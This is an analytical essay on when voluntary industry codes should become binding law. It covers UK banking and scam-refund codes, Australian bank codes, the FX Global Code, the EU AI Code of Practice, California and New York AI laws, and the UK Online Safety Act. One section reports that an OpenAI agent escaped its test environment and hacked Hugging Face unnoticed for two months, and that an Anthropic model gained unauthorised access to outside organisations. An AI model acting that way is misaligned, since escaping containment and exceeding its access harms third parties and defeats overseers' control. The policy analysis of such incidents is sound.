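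The lack of sanctions seems to have mattered most. Finney and Gilmore, in *Retail banking conduct of business*, attribute the FSA's decision to dissatisfaction with the Board's enforcement powers and with self-regulation generally. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advised the FSA on behalf of consumers, also thought the code lacked a strong overarching principle of fairness and had flaws in its governance. The code did promise fair dealing, so the panel presumably objected that this promise did not govern the rest of the code.

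A new European law on payments also forced a decision about the code, because it required the FSA to supervise banks' payment services from November 2009. If the code had survived unchanged, the FSA would have enforced the rules on payments from a current account, while an industry body would have overseen the rest of the account.

The FSA published its proposals in November 2008, and its rules took effect on 1 November 2009. It applied its general principles for businesses in full to deposit-taking and added a short sourcebook of rules for retail banking. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the FSA particularly wanted to enforce its sixth principle, that a firm must pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly. Every bank, building society and credit union had to comply, whether or not it had subscribed to the code. Professional Adviser's *FSA outlines tougher retail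 banking supervision* reports that the FSA could now fine firms that did not comply.

The new rules were binding, but they were not always more precise. One required banks to give customers who switch accounts a "prompt and efficient" service. *New FSA banking regulation aims to promote fairness for consumers* reports that this rule applied more widely than the code's commitments on switching. However, the rule did not set a number of days for "prompt". In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the conversion increased obligation and delegation, and may have reduced precision. That trade can be worthwhile if the regulator is willing to explain what its wording means.

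The FSA replaced only the non-lending parts of the code, because another agency, the Office of Fair Trading, licensed most consumer credit. The banks wrote a new voluntary Lending Code to cover the rest, and it took effect on the same day as the FSA's rules, according to DMH Stallard's *BBA publishes update on new Lending Code* (2009). A customer's savings account therefore came under the FSA's rules, while the same bank's conduct on credit cards still depended partly on a voluntary code. The Consumer Panel had supported the FSA's plan but wanted it to cover all retail banking.

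### Reimbursing victims of payment scams

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a builder whose invoice is due. British banks already had to refund most payments that a customer had not authorised, but this did not cover APP scams because the victims had authorised the payments. In 2016 the consumer group Which? complained to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). The PSR set up a steering group in 2018, with equal numbers from the industry and consumer groups and an independent chair. The group published a draft code that September, and the code took effect in May 2019.

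The drafters had about a year, and the industry held only half the seats. The code clearly stated its main promise, that a signatory would reimburse a customer who was not to blame, but the exceptions were much looser. A bank could refuse if the customer had ignored an "effective" warning or had no "reasonable basis" for believing that the payment was genuine. Each bank judged this for its own customers, who could take a refusal to an ombudsman.

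Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, gives figures for the code and for the mandatory scheme that replaced it in October 2024. The PSR publishes a separate figure for claims the scheme covers.

| Firms and period | Share of lost money reimbursed |
|---|---|
| Code members, 2023 | 68% |
| Non-members except TSB, 2023 | 17% |
| All non-members, 2023 | 48% |
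| All firms, before the mandatory scheme | 54% |
| All firms, first year of the scheme | 65% |
| Claims the scheme covers, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% |

TSB never signed the code, but the bank had its own refund guarantee and reimbursed about 80% of its customers' losses. Including TSB raises the non-members' average from 17% to 48%, which implies that it accounted for about half of their losses (0.49 × 80 + 0.51 × 17 ≈ 48). A company outside a code may therefore do more than the signatories, so a list of members is a poor guide to who protects customers. But most of the other non-members did far less than the members. The code covered around 90% of relevant transactions by 2022, yet average scam losses were almost four times as high on transactions outside it.

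Frontier Economics notes that implementation also varied considerably among signatories. This is to be expected when each bank decides for itself what counts as a reasonable basis.

Under the mandatory scheme, the customer's bank must normally refund an eligible victim within five business days, up to £85,000, and may deduct up to £100. The PSR had planned a £415,000 limit but cut it shortly before the scheme began, after payment firms warned about the cost. More than 99% of reimbursable claims fall below the lower limit, so the cut affected few people. The regulator also narrowed the grounds for refusal. Customers must take notice of relevant warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to involve the police where required. A bank cannot refuse a claim on these grounds if the customer's vulnerability made it materially harder to avoid the scam.

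The largest change was that the bank receiving the stolen money now pays half of each refund. Under the voluntary system, receiving banks generally paid nothing, even though they open and monitor the accounts fraudsters use. Every bank receives some stolen money, so each had a reason not to promise to pay for it.

The rise from 54% to 65% is smaller than many people would expect from a mandatory scheme, partly because these figures include scams the scheme does not cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. For claims within the scheme, the PSR (2026) reports that firms had returned 88% of the money, or £316 million, by the end of March 2026. The 88% is not comparable with the 54% because it leaves out claims that firms do not have to pay.

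Reimbursement rates still differ widely between banks, ranging from 21% at one firm to 94% at another in the scheme's first year. Some of the gap comes from how firms record scams, and some from how many of their customers fall for scams outside the scheme. The rest depends on how strictly each firm judges its customers' caution, whether it deducts the £100, and whether it pays above the limit. A binding rule that requires judgement will still produce different results, although fewer than a voluntary one.

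Frontier Economics also estimates that scam losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Victims had not yet reported all the scams from that year, and counting the likely reduction in those adds £18 million. But international scams, which the scheme does not cover, increased by £39 million, and fraudsters may have moved there because of the scheme. If the scheme caused the whole increase, the net benefit after both adjustments is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

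The scheme applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. Frontier Economics argues that the scheme was a key cause of the fall, because losses fell most at firms that had the highest fraud rates beforehand. Stronger incentives could explain this, but so could the tendency of firms with unusually bad figures to move back towards the average the next year. Better evidence comes from interviews and surveys in which firms named the scheme as an important reason for tightening their controls. Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is larger than its estimate, since fraud would probably have grown without the scheme.

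The PSR had also started publishing each large bank's fraud and reimbursement figures in October 2023. Banks used them to compare themselves with competitors, but there is little evidence that publication changed how they prevented fraud or refunded victims. In this case, having to pay influenced banks more.

### Australia's enforceable provisions

Australian banks published their first code in 1993 after a parliamentary committee recommended one, according to *Revisiting the Australian Code of Banking Practice* (2015). In 2019 a royal commission (a public inquiry with legal powers) into misconduct in finance, led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, concluded that such codes needed legal backing. Treasury's *Recommendation 1.15* quotes Hayne as writing that "some provisions of the codes should be picked up and applied as law."

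Under Hayne's proposal, the banks would still write the code, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, would approve it. Selected promises would become "enforceable code provisions", so that breaking one would be against the law. The Australian Banking Association's *Enforceability of Codes* (2019) supported this on condition that the code kept its self-regulatory character.

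Parliament adopted the idea in December 2020. The mechanism, as described in ASIC's *Codes of conduct for the financial services and credit sectors* (2025), works like this:

1. The industry body that owns the code decides whether to seek ASIC's approval at all.
2. It identifies any provisions that it is willing to make enforceable.
3. Each provision must be a commitment to a particular person about their dealings with the company, and a breach must be likely to cause that person significant and direct harm.
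4. ASIC and the industry body must agree on the provision, which must be clear enough to have legal effect.
5. If a company then breaks it, ASIC can seek a penalty in court, and customers who lost money can sue.

The maximum penalty is 300 penalty units, or A$99,000 at the 2025 rate of A$330 a unit. The government can also impose a mandatory code by regulation, with penalties of up to 1,000 units.

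As of December 2025, no approved code contained an enforceable provision, and the government had not made a mandatory code. The banks' current code, in force since February 2025, has no enforceable provisions because the Australian Banking Association did not identify any, according to ASIC's *Explanatory Statement* (2024). General insurers also avoided enforceable provisions in the revised code they sent ASIC in October 2026. That code would instead become part of each customer's insurance contract, according to the Insurance Council of Australia's *ASIC's Update to Regulatory Guide 183* (2025).

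The banks had a chance to choose provisions to make binding in 2021, when they commissioned Mike Callaghan, a former Treasury official, to review their code. After consulting widely, he found only two candidates. ASIC's *Proposed changes to the Banking Code of Practice* (2023) describes both and what happened to them.

One promise in the banks' code was to treat customers in a "fair, reasonable and ethical manner". Callaghan recommended making it enforceable unless the banks aligned it with the statutory duty to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly", and the association chose to align it. Companies already face penalties for breaching the statutory duty, so the banks could reasonably say that a second, slightly different standard would cause confusion. But the revised promise drops the word "ethical" and requires no more than the law does.

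The other candidate was a new commitment to have proper systems for complying with the code. The association replied that this did not fit Hayne's test because it concerned a bank's internal operations and was not a promise to a customer. That is a fair reading of the test, which excludes much of what makes a code effective.

Few promises can meet all the conditions. ASIC warns that broad or aspirational promises may not qualify, and companies object that precise promises overlapping with existing law expose them to being penalised twice for the same act. That leaves precise promises that go beyond the law, which companies have the most reason to keep voluntary.

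A narrower test matters more because the law does not let ASIC choose the enforceable provisions without the industry's agreement. When one respondent to a consultation asked for mandatory provisions in areas of serious harm, ASIC (2025) replied that it had no power to require them. It can refuse to approve a code, but says it would not normally do so only because the code lacked enforceable provisions. An industry that disliked ASIC's demands could also operate without an approved code. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, by contrast, could write her own standard when an industry draft fell short.

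The banks' code still has some force. Its promises are part of the contract between a bank and its customer, who can complain to the bank and then to an independent complaints authority. A separate committee monitors the banks and can impose sanctions. ASIC's power of approval also had some effect. The association had proposed dropping the promise to act as a "diligent and prudent banker" when lending to individuals, which it said duplicated the law. Financial Rights Legal Centre's *ASIC Consultation Paper 373 Banking Code of Practice* objected that breaches were common and that the association mainly wanted less oversight. The approved code still includes the promise.

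The association had years to revise the code, but it left some of the wording open and decided against some firmer duties. The review began in 2021, the association sent ASIC a draft in August 2023, and the code took effect in February 2025, more than three years after the review ended. Some changes are precise, such as raising the borrowing limit for small businesses the code protects from A$3 million to A$5 million. Others are looser. Before accepting a guarantee for someone else's loan, a bank must "take reasonable steps" to ensure that it meets the guarantor, so it can comply without any meeting taking place. Callaghan had also proposed that banks audit their compliance with the guarantee rules and check each guarantee before enforcing it, but the association rejected both proposals.

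### A code that has stayed voluntary

The FX Global Code covers the wholesale currency market, where banks, funds and companies traded about $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025. It followed a scandal in which traders at large banks shared clients' confidential orders in chat rooms and manipulated benchmark exchange rates. Regulators in several countries fined the banks billions of dollars. In May 2015 central banks, working through the Bank for International Settlements, set up a group to write a single code with the industry. The full text, published two years later, set out 55 principles on matters such as handling orders and sharing information.

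The code imposes no legal duties. More than a thousand firms have signed a public statement of commitment to it. Most of the principles state what firms "should" do, and allow them to adjust their steps to their size and the complexity of their trading. Much of the code is vague by the five tests, even though the drafters had two years and included central bankers.

Supporters of the voluntary approach point out that currency trades constantly cross borders, so no single regulator could write the rules, and that simple currency exchanges fall outside much of securities law. Both parties are usually professionals who, unlike ordinary bank customers, can refuse to deal with a firm that has not signed the code. Central banks are large customers themselves, and many expect the firms they trade with to commit to it.

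A voluntary code can also be changed quickly. Many dealers use "last look", which lets them reject a customer's order during a short delay after quoting a price. Under the May 2017 text, trading on the customer's information during that delay was likely to be inconsistent with good practice. After objections, the committee that maintains the code changed the wording in December 2017 to say that firms should not do it. Regulators would have struggled to agree on such a change across the major trading centres in seven months.

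There is good evidence that firms have adopted the code, but much less that it has changed what they do. Firms assess themselves, and the committee relies largely on surveys of the market. Banks have been readier to sign than investment funds and ordinary companies. The code encourages firms to use settlement systems in which neither side pays unless the other does. In one of the few outside measures, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements estimated that the share of trading with this protection fell from 50% in 2013 to 40% in 2019. Part of that fall came before the code, and trading grew in currencies that the main system does not handle, so the code may have had an effect that these figures don't show.

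Prosecutors can still charge currency traders with fraud or price-fixing, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has formally recognised the code as a guide to proper conduct in markets that the regulator's detailed rules do not cover. The currency market's experience therefore supports using a voluntary code where customers are powerful and the worst conduct is already illegal, but it offers little evidence about codes that protect the public.

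### When to convert a code, and what it costs

These four codes had different histories, but none of them had a very tight deadline:

| Code | Time to write | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Banking Code | About two years | Mostly specific rules | Regulator's rules replaced all but the lending parts in 2009 |
| UK scam code | About a year | Clear promise, loose exceptions | Mandatory scheme since October 2024 |
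| Australian banking code, 2025 version | More than three years, including the review | Mixed | Contracts with customers; no enforceable provisions |
| FX Global Code | Two years | Mostly broad principles | None of its own |

The case for making a voluntary code binding is strongest when signatories and other companies treat the public very differently. British scam victims recovered either 68% or 17% of their losses depending on where they banked, and most people do not check which codes a bank has signed before choosing it. Even a code that most companies have signed does little to protect the public if the harm is concentrated among those that stayed out.

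A regulator should also consider making a code binding when the body that monitors it finds breaches but has no sanction that companies fear, as with the Banking Code. Rewriting the commitments would not help much in that case. Binding rules are also worth considering when the most useful duty falls on companies that gain nothing by volunteering, such as the banks that receive stolen money. If signatories only interpret the same words differently, a regulator could try clearer definitions first, since such differences have persisted under the mandatory scam scheme.

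Making a voluntary code binding takes time. The FSA needed a year to replace most of the Banking Code, but it already supervised the banks and had general principles to apply. The scam code lasted more than five years before mandatory reimbursement began, and the PSR finished its main policy ten months before the start date so that firms could prepare.

The new rules cost money to follow, and harm may move outside their scope. Frontier Economics' least favourable estimate for the scam scheme is a small net loss, almost entirely because of the international scams. A regulator can reduce the risk of harm moving by defining the scope broadly. Some of those Frontier Economics consulted argued that stronger incentives should apply to online platforms and telephone companies, where many scams begin, as well as to banks.

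Customers can also lose protections, because once a law covers a subject, the owner of a code may delete the corresponding promise as unnecessary. A customer can enforce a contractual promise personally, while a regulator may have to enforce the statute. ASIC noted that courts and the complaints authority had also interpreted some of the banks' promises differently from the legislation. It now expects an industry that wants to delete such a promise to show that the law gives customers at least the same protection and remedies.

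Making only part of a code binding avoids some of these drawbacks, because the industry keeps the rest of its code and the regulator enforces only the most important promises. Hayne's proposal was sensible in that respect, but Australia made the mistake of letting the industry choose which promises would be enforceable. A government copying the idea could let the regulator choose them after consultation, and give companies a right to challenge the choice in court.

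## Enforcing AI safety commitments whose terms are still open

When British regulators became dissatisfied with the codes on banking and payment scams, they replaced them with binding rules. AI regulators have mostly kept the drafters' wording and attached legal consequences to it. The EU treats its voluntary code as evidence of whether a company has obeyed the AI Act, while California and New York require each large developer to follow the safety framework it wrote. Both approaches depend on terms that the drafters left open, so an authority often has to decide what a commitment means before it can punish anyone for breaking it.

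### How the EU code gets its legal effect

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed the code, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

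Following the code is one way for a company to show that it has met these duties. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate for that purpose on 1 August 2025. But the Commission also states that the code "does not impose obligations", so a signatory that ignores a commitment does not break the law by that alone. To fine it, the Commission would have to show that its conduct also breached the Act.

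Signing still matters because it changes what the regulator examines. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) states that, for signatories, the regulator will focus on adherence to the code. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The code is therefore the practical standard for both groups, although it is not binding on either.

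The Act reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised technical standards, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, although Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes signing the code as creating one. The Commission could give a code "general validity" across the EU until the Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, deleted that power. The Commission therefore cannot extend the code to a whole sector, whereas Australia's eSafety Commissioner did so by registering one.

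### From dialogue to fines

For a year the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself and require corrective measures, and the Commission can impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office still expects to talk to companies first and use its formal powers if that fails.

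The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the regulation that governs these powers. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for the means to inspect and alter its state during a test. It can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

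The Commission can also accept promises from a company about a particular risk and make them binding by decision. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. This could turn a general phrase in the code into a definite duty for one company.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.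 More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and can fine the company if it ignores that too.

### What open wording does to an enforcer

Suppose the AI Office thinks a company released a model too hastily. If outside testers had five days, the Office can compare that with the code's suggested minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. But if the Office objects that the safety margin was not "appropriate", it must first work out what margin would have been appropriate, then defend that view against a company that knows the model better and can fairly say nobody had told it the standard.

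Open wording also makes companies hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies test for biological risk with different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI took the cautious approach and counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report its model as less dangerous, and the code does not clearly forbid this. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of such judgement calls, and that each developer state what it chose.

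An enforcer with few staff has good reason to start with breaches that are easy to prove. The copyright requests fit this pattern, since they went to developers with easily verified lapses: they had not published the required form on training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission risks punishing missing paperwork while leaving poor risk assessments unchallenged.

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The code's drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to between five and 15 companies, so the unit would have roughly three to eight people per company if they did nothing else. A panel of 60 independent experts assists them. That may be enough to read the companies' documents, but checking the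 claims in them takes much more work. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested a term that the legislators had left open. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there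 had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, and also about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The OpenAI model was unreleased, so *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the hack probably fell outside the duty to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that a model kept in-house is out of scope.

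The scope of the exemption depends largely on when development ends. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* reads it as covering only the period before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On that view, a developer whose staff already use a model for everyday work could not call it a research project. Apollo Research acknowledges some uncertainty, because the Act's provision on general-purpose models mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service. Article 55 supports Apollo Research's reading, since it requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, but that duty might begin only once the model is on the market.

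*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen maintains the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify the reporting duty through the code or guidance. That could help if the Act already covers such incidents, but the Commission itself says the code cannot extend the Act. If the courts read the Act narrowly, only legislators can extend it to these incidents.

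Even a clear duty would depend on companies noticing what their models do. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' behaviour, which was discovered about two months later because of an unrelated outage. The code's reporting periods start when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report.

### Filling in one open term

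Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice* requires companies to define who is responsible for systemic risk and to describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks. It names four responsibilities, and the last column here follows the code's own examples:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
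| Ownership | Managing the risks that part of the business creates | The head of research or of products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them | A chief risk officer who runs neither research nor products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the system works | An internal or outside auditor |

The arrangement is fairly specific, but the code lets companies adapt it to their structure and to the risks of their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 published frameworks in 2025. Nine scored 25% or less for naming who owns each risk, and only Microsoft's did so explicitly. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its framework did not make clear whether this person owned the risks or only advised those who did.

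The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (EU Publications Office, October 2026) interprets the measure using the standard methods of EU law, which are based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. It then compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

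A company that names one officer as both owner and monitor of its risks shows how these methods narrow an open term. In ordinary language, an owner is someone who manages the risk, so an officer who only gives advice would not qualify. The surrounding text lists ownership and monitoring separately, which suggests that they are different jobs. The purpose of separating them is to have someone without a commercial stake in a release check the people who have one, and combining the posts defeats that purpose. Proportionality might still excuse a company with 30 employees. The AI Office could then ask a large developer specifically whether the person who monitors the risk also runs research or products.

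The checklist has no legal force of its own. The AI Office can issue guidance on the code's concepts, and EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or explain why it hasn't. A study carries less weight than such guidelines, and no guidance can add duties to the Act or bind a court. But following the checklist will give a company a good answer when the AI Office asks about Measure 8.1, and any company that departs from it will probably have to explain why.

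Interpreting the code would also affect more companies than revising it. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, but signatories will have to decide whether to sign the new text, and they can withdraw at any time. Guidance applies to the text they have already signed. If it required much more than that text suggests, however, signatories could reasonably object that they had agreed to something else. Other terms also need interpreting, and the AI Office has published a report from its workshop on one of them, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

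### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company sets its risk thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models, but leaves the substance to the company. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they create an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

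New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments made it similar to California's law. From 1 January 2027, when it takes effect, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws face some political risk because a federal executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

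An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework. In February 2026 *Fortune* reported an allegation by The Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Under SB 53, the company that writes a framework is also the first to interpret it, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company's reading was wrong.

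### Promises as advertising

Consumer-protection law can apply to promises that no AI statute covers. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a company's claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choice. The FTC has applied this standard to privacy policies since the late 1990s. Companies did not have to promise privacy, but breaking such a promise could be deceptive.

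Precise promises are much easier to enforce. "We will not release a model until outside experts have tested it" is either true or false, whereas courts tend to treat "we take safety seriously" as ordinary sales talk. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is harder for a technical framework than for a claim on a product page. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaches it.

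In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The subpoenas do not establish that either company misled anyone.

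### Companies may promise less

If the law holds a company to its own safety commitments, the company has a reason to commit to less. Suppose a developer normally gives outside testers 30 days but expects to fall short on one release in ten. If it promises 30 days and each failure costs it $1 million, the promise costs an average of $100,000 per release. Promising "adequate time" would cost almost nothing, even if the developer treated its testers the same way.

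Anthropic's documents are consistent with this. Its voluntary policy is separate from its SB 53 framework, so the company can leave its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law makes binding. It removed its promise to pause in the month after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and the timing does not show that the law influenced the decision.

The size of the problem depends on what else the law requires:

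| Law | What the company must follow | If it promises less |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Act's duties, with the code as evidence | Its duties stay the same, and it may face more questions |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Its own framework, on subjects the law lists | It has less to comply with, but must still cover every subject |
| FTC Act | What it tells consumers | There is less to enforce |

The EU deals best with companies that commit to little, because a company cannot shrink its duties under the AI Act by writing less. But those duties are broad and can be checked only with the code's details, so the EU's approach depends on the AI Office's willingness to interpret the Act for such companies. SB 53 and RAISE list subjects that companies must cover, which is a weaker remedy because a company can cover every subject in a few loose sentences.

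Supporters of the US laws can answer that the penalties are too small to push companies into making vague commitments. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies SB 53 covers, and bad publicity and legal costs probably worry them more. The law also excuses statements about risk that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which protects a company whose honest promise turns out to be wrong. Business customers may also want firm commitments, and a developer that offers only vague ones could lose those customers.

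Little may also be lost if companies withdraw promises they never expected to keep, since the public learns more from a short framework that a company follows than from a long one it ignores. But this doesn't apply to a commitment that a company would have kept most of the time, such as the 30 days for testers.

A state legislature could also discourage vague wording by having courts interpret unclear safety frameworks against the companies that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have gained nothing from the ambiguity in its framework, and its lawyers would have had a reason to remove it before publication. Companies might respond by leaving commitments out, so the rule would work only alongside a list of commitments that every framework must contain.

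## Preventing a code from becoming the most that companies do

Regulators usually expect companies to do more than a code requires. If none do, every signatory can still keep its commitments, and an honest monitor can confirm this, while companies drop or never try safeguards that the code leaves out.

A code can become the most that companies do if the law treats following it as enough. A modest code can also have this effect by reducing support for a stricter law. Companies can bring this about by issuing their own code while officials are still drafting a tougher one.

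### Section 49 of the UK Online Safety Act

A code can become the most that companies do even when a regulator writes it. Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* gives online services broad duties to assess and reduce the risks to their users. Section 41 requires the regulator, Ofcom, to write codes that recommend measures for meeting those duties. Under section 49, a company that takes the measures a code recommends for a duty counts as complying with that duty.

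This is a safe harbour, the kind of rule that Rickard wanted to keep out of Australia's codes. A company that follows the code does not have to show that its measures are sufficient. Companies may protect their users in other ways, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that they must then show that their alternative is sufficient.

Suppose an extra safeguard would cost a platform £5 million a year. Without a safe harbour, there might be a 2% chance each year that Ofcom would find the code's measures inadequate for that platform and fine it £300 million. The expected fine is £6 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. With the safe harbour, that risk is zero, so the safeguard is worth buying only if the gains in reputation or custom are worth more than £5 million a year.

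Campaigners objected to Ofcom's first codes while it was still consulting on them. The Online Safety Act Network, which monitors how Ofcom carries out the Act, focused on risks that companies identify but the codes don't address. For example, a video service might learn from its risk assessment that adults are using livestreams to approach children. If the codes contain no measure for that risk, the service can do nothing about it and still count as complying. A joint civil society briefing, 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), criticised Ofcom for concentrating on taking content down and not requiring safer design of features such as livestreaming, disappearing posts and recommendation systems.

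The children's charity 5Rights Foundation also warned, in *Holes not fixed*, of a "race to the bottom" in which companies that already went beyond the codes would roll back existing protections. It said that Ofcom had broadly dismissed the concern. The incentives make a roll-back plausible, but the charity was making a prediction, and a company might keep its old safeguards for commercial reasons.

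If companies do no more than a code requires, how much they do depends on how ambitious the regulator is. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) records evidence that several people who had shaped the Act gave in November 2026. Jeremy Wright, a former minister, thought the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped persuade him to base it on a duty of care, pointed out that the codes concentrate on things the Act mentions by name, such as takedown systems and age checks. Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft bill, disputed Ofcom's view that the Act does not oblige platforms to search for illegal content. But a platform that follows the codes has little reason to care who is right, because section 49 protects it either way.

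Ofcom reported in October 2026 that the new measures had not significantly changed the amount of harm children suffer on social media, according to *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026). This doesn't show that section 49 is to blame, because the children's duties had applied only since July 2025 and enforcement had barely begun. Wright also suggested that the lack of change might mean the Act was keeping pace with a growing number of harms.

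### Why companies want certainty

The main argument for a safe harbour is that people should be able to tell in advance what the law requires of them. In his commentary *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the lawyer Smith (2026) treats this as a basic principle of the rule of law and of European human rights law. He points out that Schedule 4 of the Act requires the codes to be clear and detailed enough for companies to understand what each measure involves. Clear codes can also benefit users, because a platform that is unsure what the law requires may delete lawful posts to be safe.

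His case is stronger because so many of the providers are small. The government estimated that the Act would cover 25,000 British providers, 80% of which have fewer than ten employees. The Act also applies to forums run by volunteers. Such small organisations can follow a list, but few could judge whether an unlisted safeguard is proportionate, or afford to defend that judgement against a regulator.

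The argument for the safe harbour is much weaker for the largest platforms, which employ lawyers and risk analysts and know more about their own services than Ofcom does. Parliament could keep the safe harbour for small services and limit it for large ones to the risks that the codes address. If a large video service then found a danger in its livestreams that the codes didn't cover, the service would have to deal with it.

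Three years after the Act became law, people were still arguing over whether to amend it. Smith notes that the Online Safety Network had published a ten-point plan to strengthen it, while the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation critical of the Act, had published a 41-point report on how to fix it. On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament one new code and amendments to four existing ones. The minister's statement, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), lists the additions, which include technology to detect previously unidentified child abuse images.

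Ofcom had opened this round of changes on 30 June 2025, with *Online Safety* (2025). So for more than 16 months after the regulator decided that the codes might need strengthening, a service could follow them in full without looking for new abuse images. Under a safe harbour, the old minimum remains legally enough until the code is revised.

### Experiments on modest codes and public demand

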